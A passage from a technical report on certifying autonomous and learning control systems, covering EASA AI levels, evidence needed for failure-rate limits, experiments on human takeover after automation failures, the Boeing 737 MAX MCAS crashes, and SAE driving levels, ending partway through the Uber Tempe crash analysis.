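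As in ISO 26262, removing a human or a safeguard does not change the severity column. But the effect of autonomy on the index depends heavily on the column. Going from influential to autonomous software moves the index from 3 to 1 for a catastrophic hazard and does not change it for a negligible one.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI in aviation by how much authority the person using it keeps. The levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper start at 1A, and EASA's conference paper of September 2026 adds a Level 0 for AI that processes information in the background:

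| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Can check every decision and stop any action |
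| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | Monitors the AI and can stop any action |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in after an alert, if safety requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part in the operation |

EASA's Issue 02 gives examples such as a suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes (1B) and an automatic landing that the pilot can abandon (2A). At 2B, a virtual co-pilot could divide the work with a human pilot and change the division during the flight. At 3A, an operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert.

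The level does not change during a flight, unlike the driver's controllability rating in a car, which can change with the situation. The level reflects the most the AI can do, even if the pilot usually flies by hand. A manufacturer that is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one.

EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of how critical an application is, and notes that even a 1A application could be safety-critical. Suppose a network sharpens a camera's view of the runway in fog but shows the runway 50 metres too far left. The pilots still make every decision, but they rely on a false picture and could crash. A robot that photographs an empty hangar at night might be at level 3B and at worst scratch some paint. EASA therefore uses both the AI level and an assurance level. The assurance level determines how rigorous most of the evidence must be, and a higher AI level adds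 objectives, many of them about how the person and the AI work together.

The two scales are not fully independent, because automating a function further may also raise its failure class. If an automatic landing system goes from 2A to 3B, for example, no pilot can abandon a bad landing. A manufacturer could keep the class from rising by adding another safeguard. EASA's draft Issue 03 allows an independent oversight system to replace the watching human in some Level 3 operations, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Such a system resembles the monitor in runtime assurance and would have the same difficulty with hazards that nobody listed.

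EASA's conference paper applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it needs approval in proportion to the risk if people rely on the output without checking it. A tool that is only meant to advise can therefore need strong evidence if nobody questions its advice.

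### Why autonomy and online learning are a difficult combination

In aviation, the more severe a failure is, the less often engineers may allow it to happen. The older European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* explains where the strictest limit came from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could each cause such an accident, each may happen at most about once per billion hours.

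Suppose a manufacturer removes the pilot from a function, and its failure goes from major to catastrophic. A conventional limit for a major failure condition is one per 100,000 hours. The new limit is 10,000 times stricter, at one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule for a failure-free record, the flying needed to demonstrate this directly rises from 300,000 hours to 3 billion. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft from the earlier example, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about five weeks to log 300,000 hours and 1,000 years to log 3 billion.

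Learning during those hours makes the demonstration harder, because each new set of weights needs its own record. For the same fleet, the results would be:

| When the weights change | Hours flown with each set | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, for the whole fleet | 250,000 | One failure per 83,000 hours |
| Daily, for the whole fleet | About 8,200 | One failure per 2,700 hours |
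| Daily, separately in each aircraft | About 8 | One failure per 2.7 hours |

A fleet that changes its weights once a month gathers almost enough evidence between updates to show that it meets the limit for major failures. A fleet of 1,200 aircraft, or an update every six weeks, would provide enough. For catastrophic failures, a month of operation provides too little evidence by a factor of 12,000. Some updates could therefore go into service before anyone could show that they met the limit for major failures, and no update could wait long enough to show that it met the limit for catastrophic ones.

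The design evidence also has to be stricter. When a malfunction's severity rises from major to catastrophic, the software moves from Level C to Level A, where EASA would not at first accept machine learning. Removing the pilot could therefore rule out even a frozen network that EASA might otherwise have considered.

An aircraft without a pilot may have more use for online learning, even though it needs stronger evidence that the learning will be safe. If a control surface breaks, a human pilot can sometimes find a new way to fly, as the F-15 pilots did when they began moving the stick diagonally. Without a pilot, the controller has to do all the adapting.

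### When autonomy reduces the harm

Autonomy can make the worst likely accident much less severe by taking people out of danger. If the X-15 had flown without a pilot, the oscillation of its control surfaces would have destroyed the aircraft but killed nobody on board. Likewise, an uncrewed truck that drives over the edge of a mine has nobody on board to kill.

This benefit comes from having no driver on board, which doesn't always require autonomy. A remotely controlled truck also keeps its driver out of danger, although autonomy may be necessary if the radio link is slow or unreliable. The effect of autonomy on severity also depends on who else the machine could harm. An uncrewed cargo aircraft can still fall on a house, and removing the driver from a taxi full of passengers takes only one person out of danger.

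Autonomy may also prevent accidents that people would have caused. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft Issue 03 would let such a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. A system can be safer overall even if its malfunctions are more severe. If human drivers have 100 accidents that kill an average of one person each, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance has 40 that kill an average of 1.5, the average accident is worse but deaths fall from 100 to 60.

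Even a fully autonomous machine can do little damage if it has little authority or energy. A driverless shuttle that never exceeds walking pace might cause only light or moderate injuries, so its severity would be S1. With constant exposure and nobody able to intervene, its total is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B, the same grade as the faster car with an attentive driver. Engineers can therefore compensate for the missing driver by limiting the shuttle's speed, as long as a malfunction cannot make it exceed the limit.

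A restricted setting can have a similar effect for more powerful machines. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains run automatically and have a good safety record. A train has enough energy to kill many people, but it cannot steer into a crowd, barriers restrict access to the tracks, and a signalling system controls where trains may go. The railway is good evidence that autonomous machines can be safe in a controlled setting, but weak evidence about a car on an open street, where many more things can go wrong.

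A human supervisor may add less protection than the ratings assume. A pilot's corrections can make matters worse, as in the F-15's pilot-induced oscillations, and a driver who rarely needs to intervene may stop watching the road. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and says that the person needs training, alerts and a workable way to take over. If drivers supervising a car cannot respond in time, its pedestrian-braking function should be rated C3 and ASIL D, even with someone behind the wheel. Experiments on how quickly and how well people take over can show whether the lower ratings are justified.

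## Experiments on people taking over when automation fails

A driver or pilot can protect against a machine's errors only if they notice the errors and can still do the job themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control, argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets out of practice, but has to take over when the plant is hardest to run. Bainbridge found it ironic that a more advanced control system may depend even more on its operator.

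Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from failed automation out-of-the-loop performance loss. A person who has been watching instead of acting may have lost some skill, or may not know what the system was doing just before it failed. If the loss grows as automation does more, a more autonomous system could have worse malfunctions even with someone at the controls.

### Grading automation

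Experimenters grade automation by stage and by level. The stage is the part of the work that the machine does. In a hospital, for example, software could:

1. draw attention to abnormal symptoms (information acquisition)
2. combine the symptoms into a diagnosis (information analysis)
3. recommend a treatment (action selection)
4. give the treatment through an infusion pump (action implementation)

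The level of automation is how much of a stage the machine takes over. At the stage of selecting a treatment, for example, the machine could offer the doctor a list, choose one treatment and go ahead unless the doctor objects, or decide without asking.

Stage and level together make up the degree of automation. With everything else equal, a system has a higher degree if it covers a later stage or works at a higher level. The scale does not measure how much more automated one system is than another, and it cannot rank a fully automatic diagnosis system against a tool that only lists treatments.

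### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises and defends the meta-analysis, which Wickens and Onnasch wrote with two others. The expected pattern, which Wickens named the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation helps while it works and does more harm when it fails.

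The experiments measured performance in many different ways, so the researchers converted the results to ranks and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares versions A, B and C, in order of increasing automation. After a breakdown, people recover best with A, then C, then B. More automation goes with worse recovery when A is compared with B or C, but with better recovery when B is compared with C. One pair out of three therefore agrees with the order of automation and two disagree:

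tau = (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33

A tau of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better recovery, and −1 that it always went with worse recovery. The averages across the experiments were:

| Measure | Number of studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
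| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation had a clear benefit during normal operation. Recovery after a breakdown was worse on average, but only five of the nine studies found this. The evidence on situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, was borderline. The reduction in workload was not statistically significant.

Tau also doesn't measure how large the losses were. The researchers counted two conditions as different only if the original study had found a statistically significant difference, so a delay of a tenth of a second could count as much as one of ten seconds, and a long delay in a very small study could count as no difference.

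Safety depends on how long the delay is. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a driver who brakes after 1.1 seconds instead of 1 still stops in time, but one who brakes after 2 seconds hits the pedestrian at 12.8 metres per second (46 km/h). The meta-analysis supports the claim that people tend to recover worse from failures of more capable automation, but it cannot show how much more severe the accidents would be.

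### When the machine starts choosing the action

The researchers found the largest losses when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In six studies that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

One plausible explanation is that people have to understand a situation to choose what to do about it. A doctor who receives a diagnosis still has to think about the patient's other illnesses before choosing a drug, while one who receives a recommended drug can simply agree.

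However, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 comes from those two alone. Both were done by a group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary is a good hypothesis for designers to test, but two studies are not enough to establish it.

If the boundary is real, it would fall roughly between EASA's AI Levels 1A (better information) and 1B (help with choosing). At Level 1B the person still makes every decision, but someone used to accepting the suggestions might already be much worse at managing without them.

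### Nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that these results apply to professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Those four gave little support to the lumberjack effect, but only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation.

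In their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four older studies that used nuclear power plant simulators. In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, recordings and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of the plant. They flagged 17 probable cases and classed 127 as normal. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that, contrary to expectation, operators had not lost track of the plant. The experiment varied displays and staffing, not the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether the operators would have done better with less automation.

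The 1998 study raised a more basic problem. Specialists had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices were active, but reasonable formulas could produce almost any classification. A real plant may have dozens of automatic devices running at once, so it can be unclear which of two situations is more automated.

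The other two studies, both from 2002, varied the automation of operators' step-by-step procedures. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. The presentation describes the participants inconsistently, as mostly engineers and as licensed operators, so it is unclear how well they represent real crews.

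The second experiment is the strongest of the four. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that eight licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete plant, under four conditions ranging from manual procedures to highly automated ones. More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' response to a failure or change their workload, and it improved their situation awareness.

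The improvement in situation awareness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning also give an effect size of 0.30 for a steady upward trend, which is large. This figure, called partial eta squared, is the share of the variation that automation accounts for after other known factors are removed. But the overall comparison of the four conditions gave an F statistic of 2.68 with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, and the standard formula converts this to

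(3 × 2.68)/(3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11

The trend may be real, but the comparison as a whole is weaker evidence than the figure of 0.30 suggests.

### Whether this was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect properly. Their most important objection was that the crews had to deal with a valve that did not close, while the automated procedures kept working. Good automatic instructions might well help a crew with a broken valve. A proper test would have required the procedure system itself to stop working or give wrong instructions.

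They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the predicted trade-off.

The operators' own ratings give more support to the lumberjack effect. They reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, a fairly large effect (partial eta squared of 0.20). Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because measured performance had not declined. Operators can misjudge their own performance, but they may also have noticed a difficulty that the experiment was too small to detect.

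A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how easily that could happen. Suppose more automation really makes 75% of crews slower to deal with a failure. An experiment compares each crew's response with and without the automation, and counts how many crews are slower with it. With eight crews, at least seven would have to be slower for the result to be statistically significant, since chance alone would produce this about 3.5% of the time. The probability of seeing it is

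8 × 0.75⁷ × 0.25 + 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.37

The experiment would therefore miss a real effect 63% of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning used a different statistical test, but eight crews are still too few to rule out a moderate loss.

These objections show that the control-room experiments are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, but not that the effect holds for complex work. Most of the evidence for it still comes from students who had learned a task shortly beforehand, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real work an open question.

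### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) have since argued, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, that researchers' definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond. A machine can break down completely, or it can work as designed but do the wrong thing because of a faulty sensor, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

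The recovery results in the 2014 meta-analysis come from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. But a neural network controller that has learned something wrong keeps running. NASA's F-15 became harder to fly even though no part had failed and every network weight followed its update law. A pilot in that position has to recognise that a working system is causing the trouble before deciding to switch it off.

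Automation can also make a takeover harder by hiding a failure. Suppose ice builds up on one wing and a learning controller gradually adds 12 degrees of aileron to keep the aircraft level. The pilot feels nothing unusual. If the controller then reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft rolls suddenly, and the pilot has to find a 12-degree correction for a problem they didn't know about. A less capable controller would have let the aircraft start to roll earlier, when the ice was thinner and the pilot had more time.

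Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes newer experiments on how failures of this kind affect people and which remedies help. Operators work individually with a simulated small reactor. In one scenario, automation pursues its own goals without detecting faults in the plant, and automatic systems work against each other. This design answers the objection that nothing was wrong with the automation, but testing operators alone leaves out the colleague who might notice the problem first.

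### Partly automated cars and AI advice

Research on cars has not produced a simple pattern either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some had found that partial automation led to an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found a workload similar to manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Looking away could plausibly slow takeovers, but it does not directly measure how well drivers recover.

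The same gap exists in nuclear research. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied workload during a simulated emergency in which computer-based procedures had two levels of automation. A lower workload could leave an operator with more attention for the plant or with less reason to monitor it, and workload alone cannot show which happened.

Software that only advises may have a similar effect. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI meant to support a decision often replaces the person's own analysis, which can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. Their argument is not based on a measured effect on recovery, but it is consistent with the suspected boundary at action selection.

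### How much a human backup is worth

A person who catches a share c of dangerous failures reduces the accident rate to

accident rate = failure rate × (1 − c)

Suppose a system fails dangerously once per 10,000 hours and its operator prevents 90% of the resulting accidents. An accident then happens once per 100,000 hours. A more capable version fails only once per 20,000 hours, but its operator is less prepared and prevents only 70%. Accidents now happen about once per 67,000 hours, so the more reliable machine and its operator are together less safe. If the new version instead failed once per 100,000 hours, it would match the original even if its operator prevented no accidents. Losing some human skill can therefore be worthwhile, but only if the machine improves enough to compensate.

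For the most critical functions, even an excellent operator is a weak safeguard. If pilots caught 99% of failures and an authority accepted that figure, the function would be allowed to fail once per 10 million hours instead of once per billion. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft from the earlier examples could then demonstrate that rate in ten years instead of 1,000, but ten years is still much too long for a network that keeps changing its weights.

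Designers can try to raise c by automating less. A 2021 presentation published by the National Academies recommends helping people diagnose a situation instead of deciding for them, but warns that this gives up some of the benefits of automation. Automating less cannot help when an aircraft needs corrections faster than any pilot could make them.

Another measure is transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing and why. According to NASA, this can reduce the greater problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. In the icing example, a display could show the growing aileron correction and sound an alert at 6 degrees, while the pilot still had time to leave the cloud. The 2014 meta-analysis did not find that better displays reduced the losses, but it included too few studies to rule this out.

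Regular practice without the automation should help preserve manual skills. Practice with partial and misleading failures is probably just as important, because someone who has trained only for a complete breakdown may wait for an alarm that never comes. None of the 18 experiments included prior training with failures, so the meta-analysis cannot show how much it would help.

Engineers should also measure c instead of assuming it. By the 3/n rule, if 300 people face an unexpected failure and all recover, the true share of people who would fail to recover is probably below 1%. Each person can take part only once, because they would expect a failure the second time. A test of this size is expensive but feasible. But the result applies only to the kinds of failure tested, and a network that keeps learning may develop new ones.

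## The Boeing 737 MAX and a function given more authority

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots did not manage to overcome an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and 346 people died. MCAS followed fixed rules and contained no neural network, so the crashes are not evidence about online learning. They are useful for examining control authority, because Boeing gave MCAS about four times as much authority during development while the pilots' role stayed the same.

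### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the new engines and their casings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash, gives two reasons why Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down. The controls must not become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, the point at which its wings lose lift, and the MAX had to handle so much like the older aircraft that pilots would not need simulator training.

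MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves a hinged flap on the stabiliser called the elevator. To avoid holding the column for long, they trim the aircraft by pressing a switch that tilts the whole stabiliser until the force on the column disappears.

MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, then moved it back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later. If a sensor was stuck on a high reading, each use of the switches stopped MCAS but also allowed it to activate again.

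Pulling back on the column normally interrupts any electric nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS because Boeing had designed the MAX to disable the interruption while MCAS was operating. MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to low speed, where flight tests had shown that the stabiliser needed to move further. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

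KNKT reports that MCAS would turn the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second, and that the stabiliser could turn at most 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. These figures show how much the revision changed:

| | Original design | Revised design at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach the limit | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
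| Activations that use up 4.2°, if pilots barely reverse them | 7 | 2 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after each activation a pilot trims enough to undo 2 degrees. That is more than enough to cancel an activation of 0.6 degrees, but it leaves 0.5 degrees after an activation of 2.5 degrees. These remainders add up, so the fifth activation starts with the stabiliser already 2 degrees out of position and drives it to the end of its travel.

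Boeing's revision changed how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, and at what airspeeds. It did not make MCAS more autonomous, since both versions acted without the pilots' approval.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

In late 2012, Boeing's pilots tested unintended MCAS activations in a simulator, using the original limit. Boeing rated them as major, the middle of aviation's five failure classes, in normal flight and as hazardous in more demanding manoeuvres.

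Boeing told the NTSB that the assessment used these assumptions, among others:

- Pilots would easily recognise the unexpected movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. If the stabiliser kept moving by itself, the memorised procedure was to switch off the electric trim with two cutout switches and turn a wheel by hand instead.

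For the simulator tests, Boeing made the stabiliser move without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause this. On a real flight, the faulty sensor would also make the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and make the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. An airline crew would therefore face several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots had to recognise.

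The rating determined how much could depend on a single sensor. The limit is one per 100,000 flight hours for major failures, one per 10 million for hazardous ones, and one per billion for catastrophic ones. KNKT estimated about one sensor failure per million hours, but based this on a single failure in the young MAX fleet. The whole 737 fleet had 25 stall warnings around take-off, mostly because of faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours.

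Both rates are well within the limit for a major failure. For a hazardous failure, the first rate is ten times too high and the second is borderline. For a catastrophic failure, they are about 1,000 and 100 times too high, respectively. The major rating also meant that Boeing did not have to analyse step by step how a single fault could set off MCAS.

### Why the rating stayed the same

After raising the limit, Boeing reviewed the rating and kept it. Its engineers considered an unintended activation at high speed the most dangerous case, and the high-speed limit had hardly changed. They rated the low-speed case minor, even with the full 2.5 degrees. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether pilots tried that case in the simulator. It writes in one passage that Boeing evaluated it there, and in others that the tests never went to 2.5 degrees.

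The larger problem was that Boeing assessed one activation at a time, starting from a trimmed aircraft. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but thought them no worse than a single one because they expected the flight crew to re-trim the aircraft after each.

This assumption hid most of the effect of the extra authority. If a pilot stops the stabiliser after three seconds, it has moved 0.81 degrees under the new limit, compared with 0.6 under the old one. If nobody stops it, it moves 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The higher limit therefore mattered most when pilots were slow to trim or trimmed too little, which Boeing had assumed would not happen.

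Boeing also did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser, although it told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the change. Every version of MCAS was fixed software, and a year passed between the revision and the aircraft's certification, so there was time to examine the new version properly.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

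On 28 October 2018, technicians in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, the captain's column began to shake at take-off, and MCAS started pushing the nose down once the crew had retracted the flaps. The crew, who had an additional pilot in the cockpit, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution. They used the cutout switches after 12 MCAS activations, then flew to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

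Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, within the assumed three seconds. But pulling the column did not stop the stabiliser, which kept moving for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. When MCAS activated a second time, he took eight seconds to trim.

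The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from activating, before retracting them. According to the NTSB, MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming after each activation, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much trim he had needed. The first officer trimmed too little. The pull needed on the column reached 103 pounds (47 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds (34 kg), and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

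On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain undid only part of the movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim because of the first.

The flight data suggest that the crew then used the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two very short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

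### What the investigators concluded

KNKT lists nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, without ranking them. They include Boeing's assumptions about pilots, MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its absence from manuals and training. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work. Several other factors involved the repair shop, the airline and the crew, who had trouble with checklists, communication and flying by hand.

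The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights had responded differently, and that none had responded as Boeing assumed. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider their safety assessments in light of every alert that a fault could set off. It also wanted the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that show a crew which action is most urgent. The NTSB stressed that these recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions, so they are not a judgement on whether the crews were at fault.

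The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The documents that Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function.

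Part of the reason was that authorities certifying a new version of an existing aircraft concentrate on what has changed and on the parts that the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not affect them, so the process could miss that an old sensor now had control over the stabiliser. The reviewers recommended also examining the parts that affect whatever has changed, which would have included the sensors.

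The JATR also found that the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's staff and knew too little about MCAS to assess their work independently. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked in the background and required no new procedures, and the FAA agreed. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the function. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* is harsher, alleging "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and criticising Boeing for rejecting an indicator light that would have made pilots aware of it.

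### The redesign

The FAA (2021) named the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's deputy administrator, described the solution to Congress (Air101, 2019). The new software compares readings from both sensors and keeps MCAS from operating if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. If MCAS does activate, it cannot do so again until the problem has been completely resolved. Boeing also limited MCAS's authority so that pilots can always counter it with the column alone.

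The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison would have prevented MCAS from activating on any of them. It would not detect two sensors that were wrong by the same amount, for example because technicians had calibrated both with the same faulty equipment. The other two changes limit the damage in that case, because the effect of a single activation cannot build up and the pilots can overpower it.

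The drawback of comparing the two sensors is that the aircraft has to fly without MCAS when they disagree. This is much safer than unintended activations, because the aircraft needs MCAS only at high angles of attack, which airliners rarely reach. If an aircraft needed a function all the time, switching it off after a disagreement could itself be dangerous, and a third sensor might be necessary to work out which reading was wrong.

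### Authority, analysis and disclosure

On an older 737, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could shake the control column and disturb the displays. On the MAX, the same fault could also make MCAS move the stabiliser repeatedly until the pilots lost control. As aviation classifies severity, MCAS made the fault more severe, because its worst likely result became the loss of the aircraft. But the extra authority mainly made a crash more likely after a sensor failed, rather than making a crash deadlier.

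The two Lion Air flights show how much the outcome depended on the crew's recovery. The aircraft, the sensor fault and the authority of MCAS were the same, but one crew landed safely and the other crashed. The comparison is not controlled, because the crew that landed had an additional pilot to help and their captain knew technicians had just replaced the sensor.

Whether the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have prevented the crashes is less clear. Repeated activations could still have added up, but more slowly, and pilots could have cancelled them with much shorter trim inputs. The investigators did not report a test of the accident flights with the original limit, so the case that greater authority was a cause rests on this reasoning.

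Boeing's poor analysis is another strong explanation for the crashes. If Boeing had rated an unintended activation as catastrophic, a single sensor would have been far too unreliable. With two sensors and a working comparison between them, MCAS could have kept its full 2.5 degrees of authority without activating on any of the three flights. High authority alone was therefore not enough to cause the crashes. Both explanations can be true, because the extra authority left much less room for error in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

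Poor disclosure alone explains less. The first Lion Air crew had never been trained on MCAS and still landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual describing repeated nose-down trim, with instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but only after the aircraft was badly out of trim. Better information would probably still have helped. KNKT believes knowing about MCAS would have improved the Lion Air pilots' chances, and a captain who understood it could have warned his first officer that it would activate again five seconds after each trim input.

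## Automated cars with and without a driver to take over

Boeing gave MCAS more authority while the pilots' role stayed the same, whereas with automated cars the human role often changes. A car with someone ready to brake and a car with nobody on board can have the same brakes, steering and top speed, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the person contributes. The cars discussed here used machine learning, but their makers changed the software by releasing new versions, so their crashes are evidence about autonomy rather than online learning.

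### Who has to act when something goes wrong

Engineers usually describe a car's automation with six levels from J3016, a document by the standards organisation SAE International:

| Level | What the car does | Who must act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver, who must watch the road |
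| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, who must watch the road |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The driver, after the car asks for help |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | The car |

At Level 2 the driver has to notice a problem, while at Level 3 the car has to notice it early enough for the driver to respond. At Level 4 the car has to deal with the problem alone, usually by reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, perhaps at the roadside. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal, despite the name.

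Like EASA's AI levels, the SAE level does not measure danger. But if a Level 4 car with nobody on board failed to brake, the failure would be rated C3, the worst controllability rating.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crossing, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Uber had designed the system to do all the driving on a mapped route, as a Level 4 system does. But the system was still under development, so an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, as with a Level 2 system.

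The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
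| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
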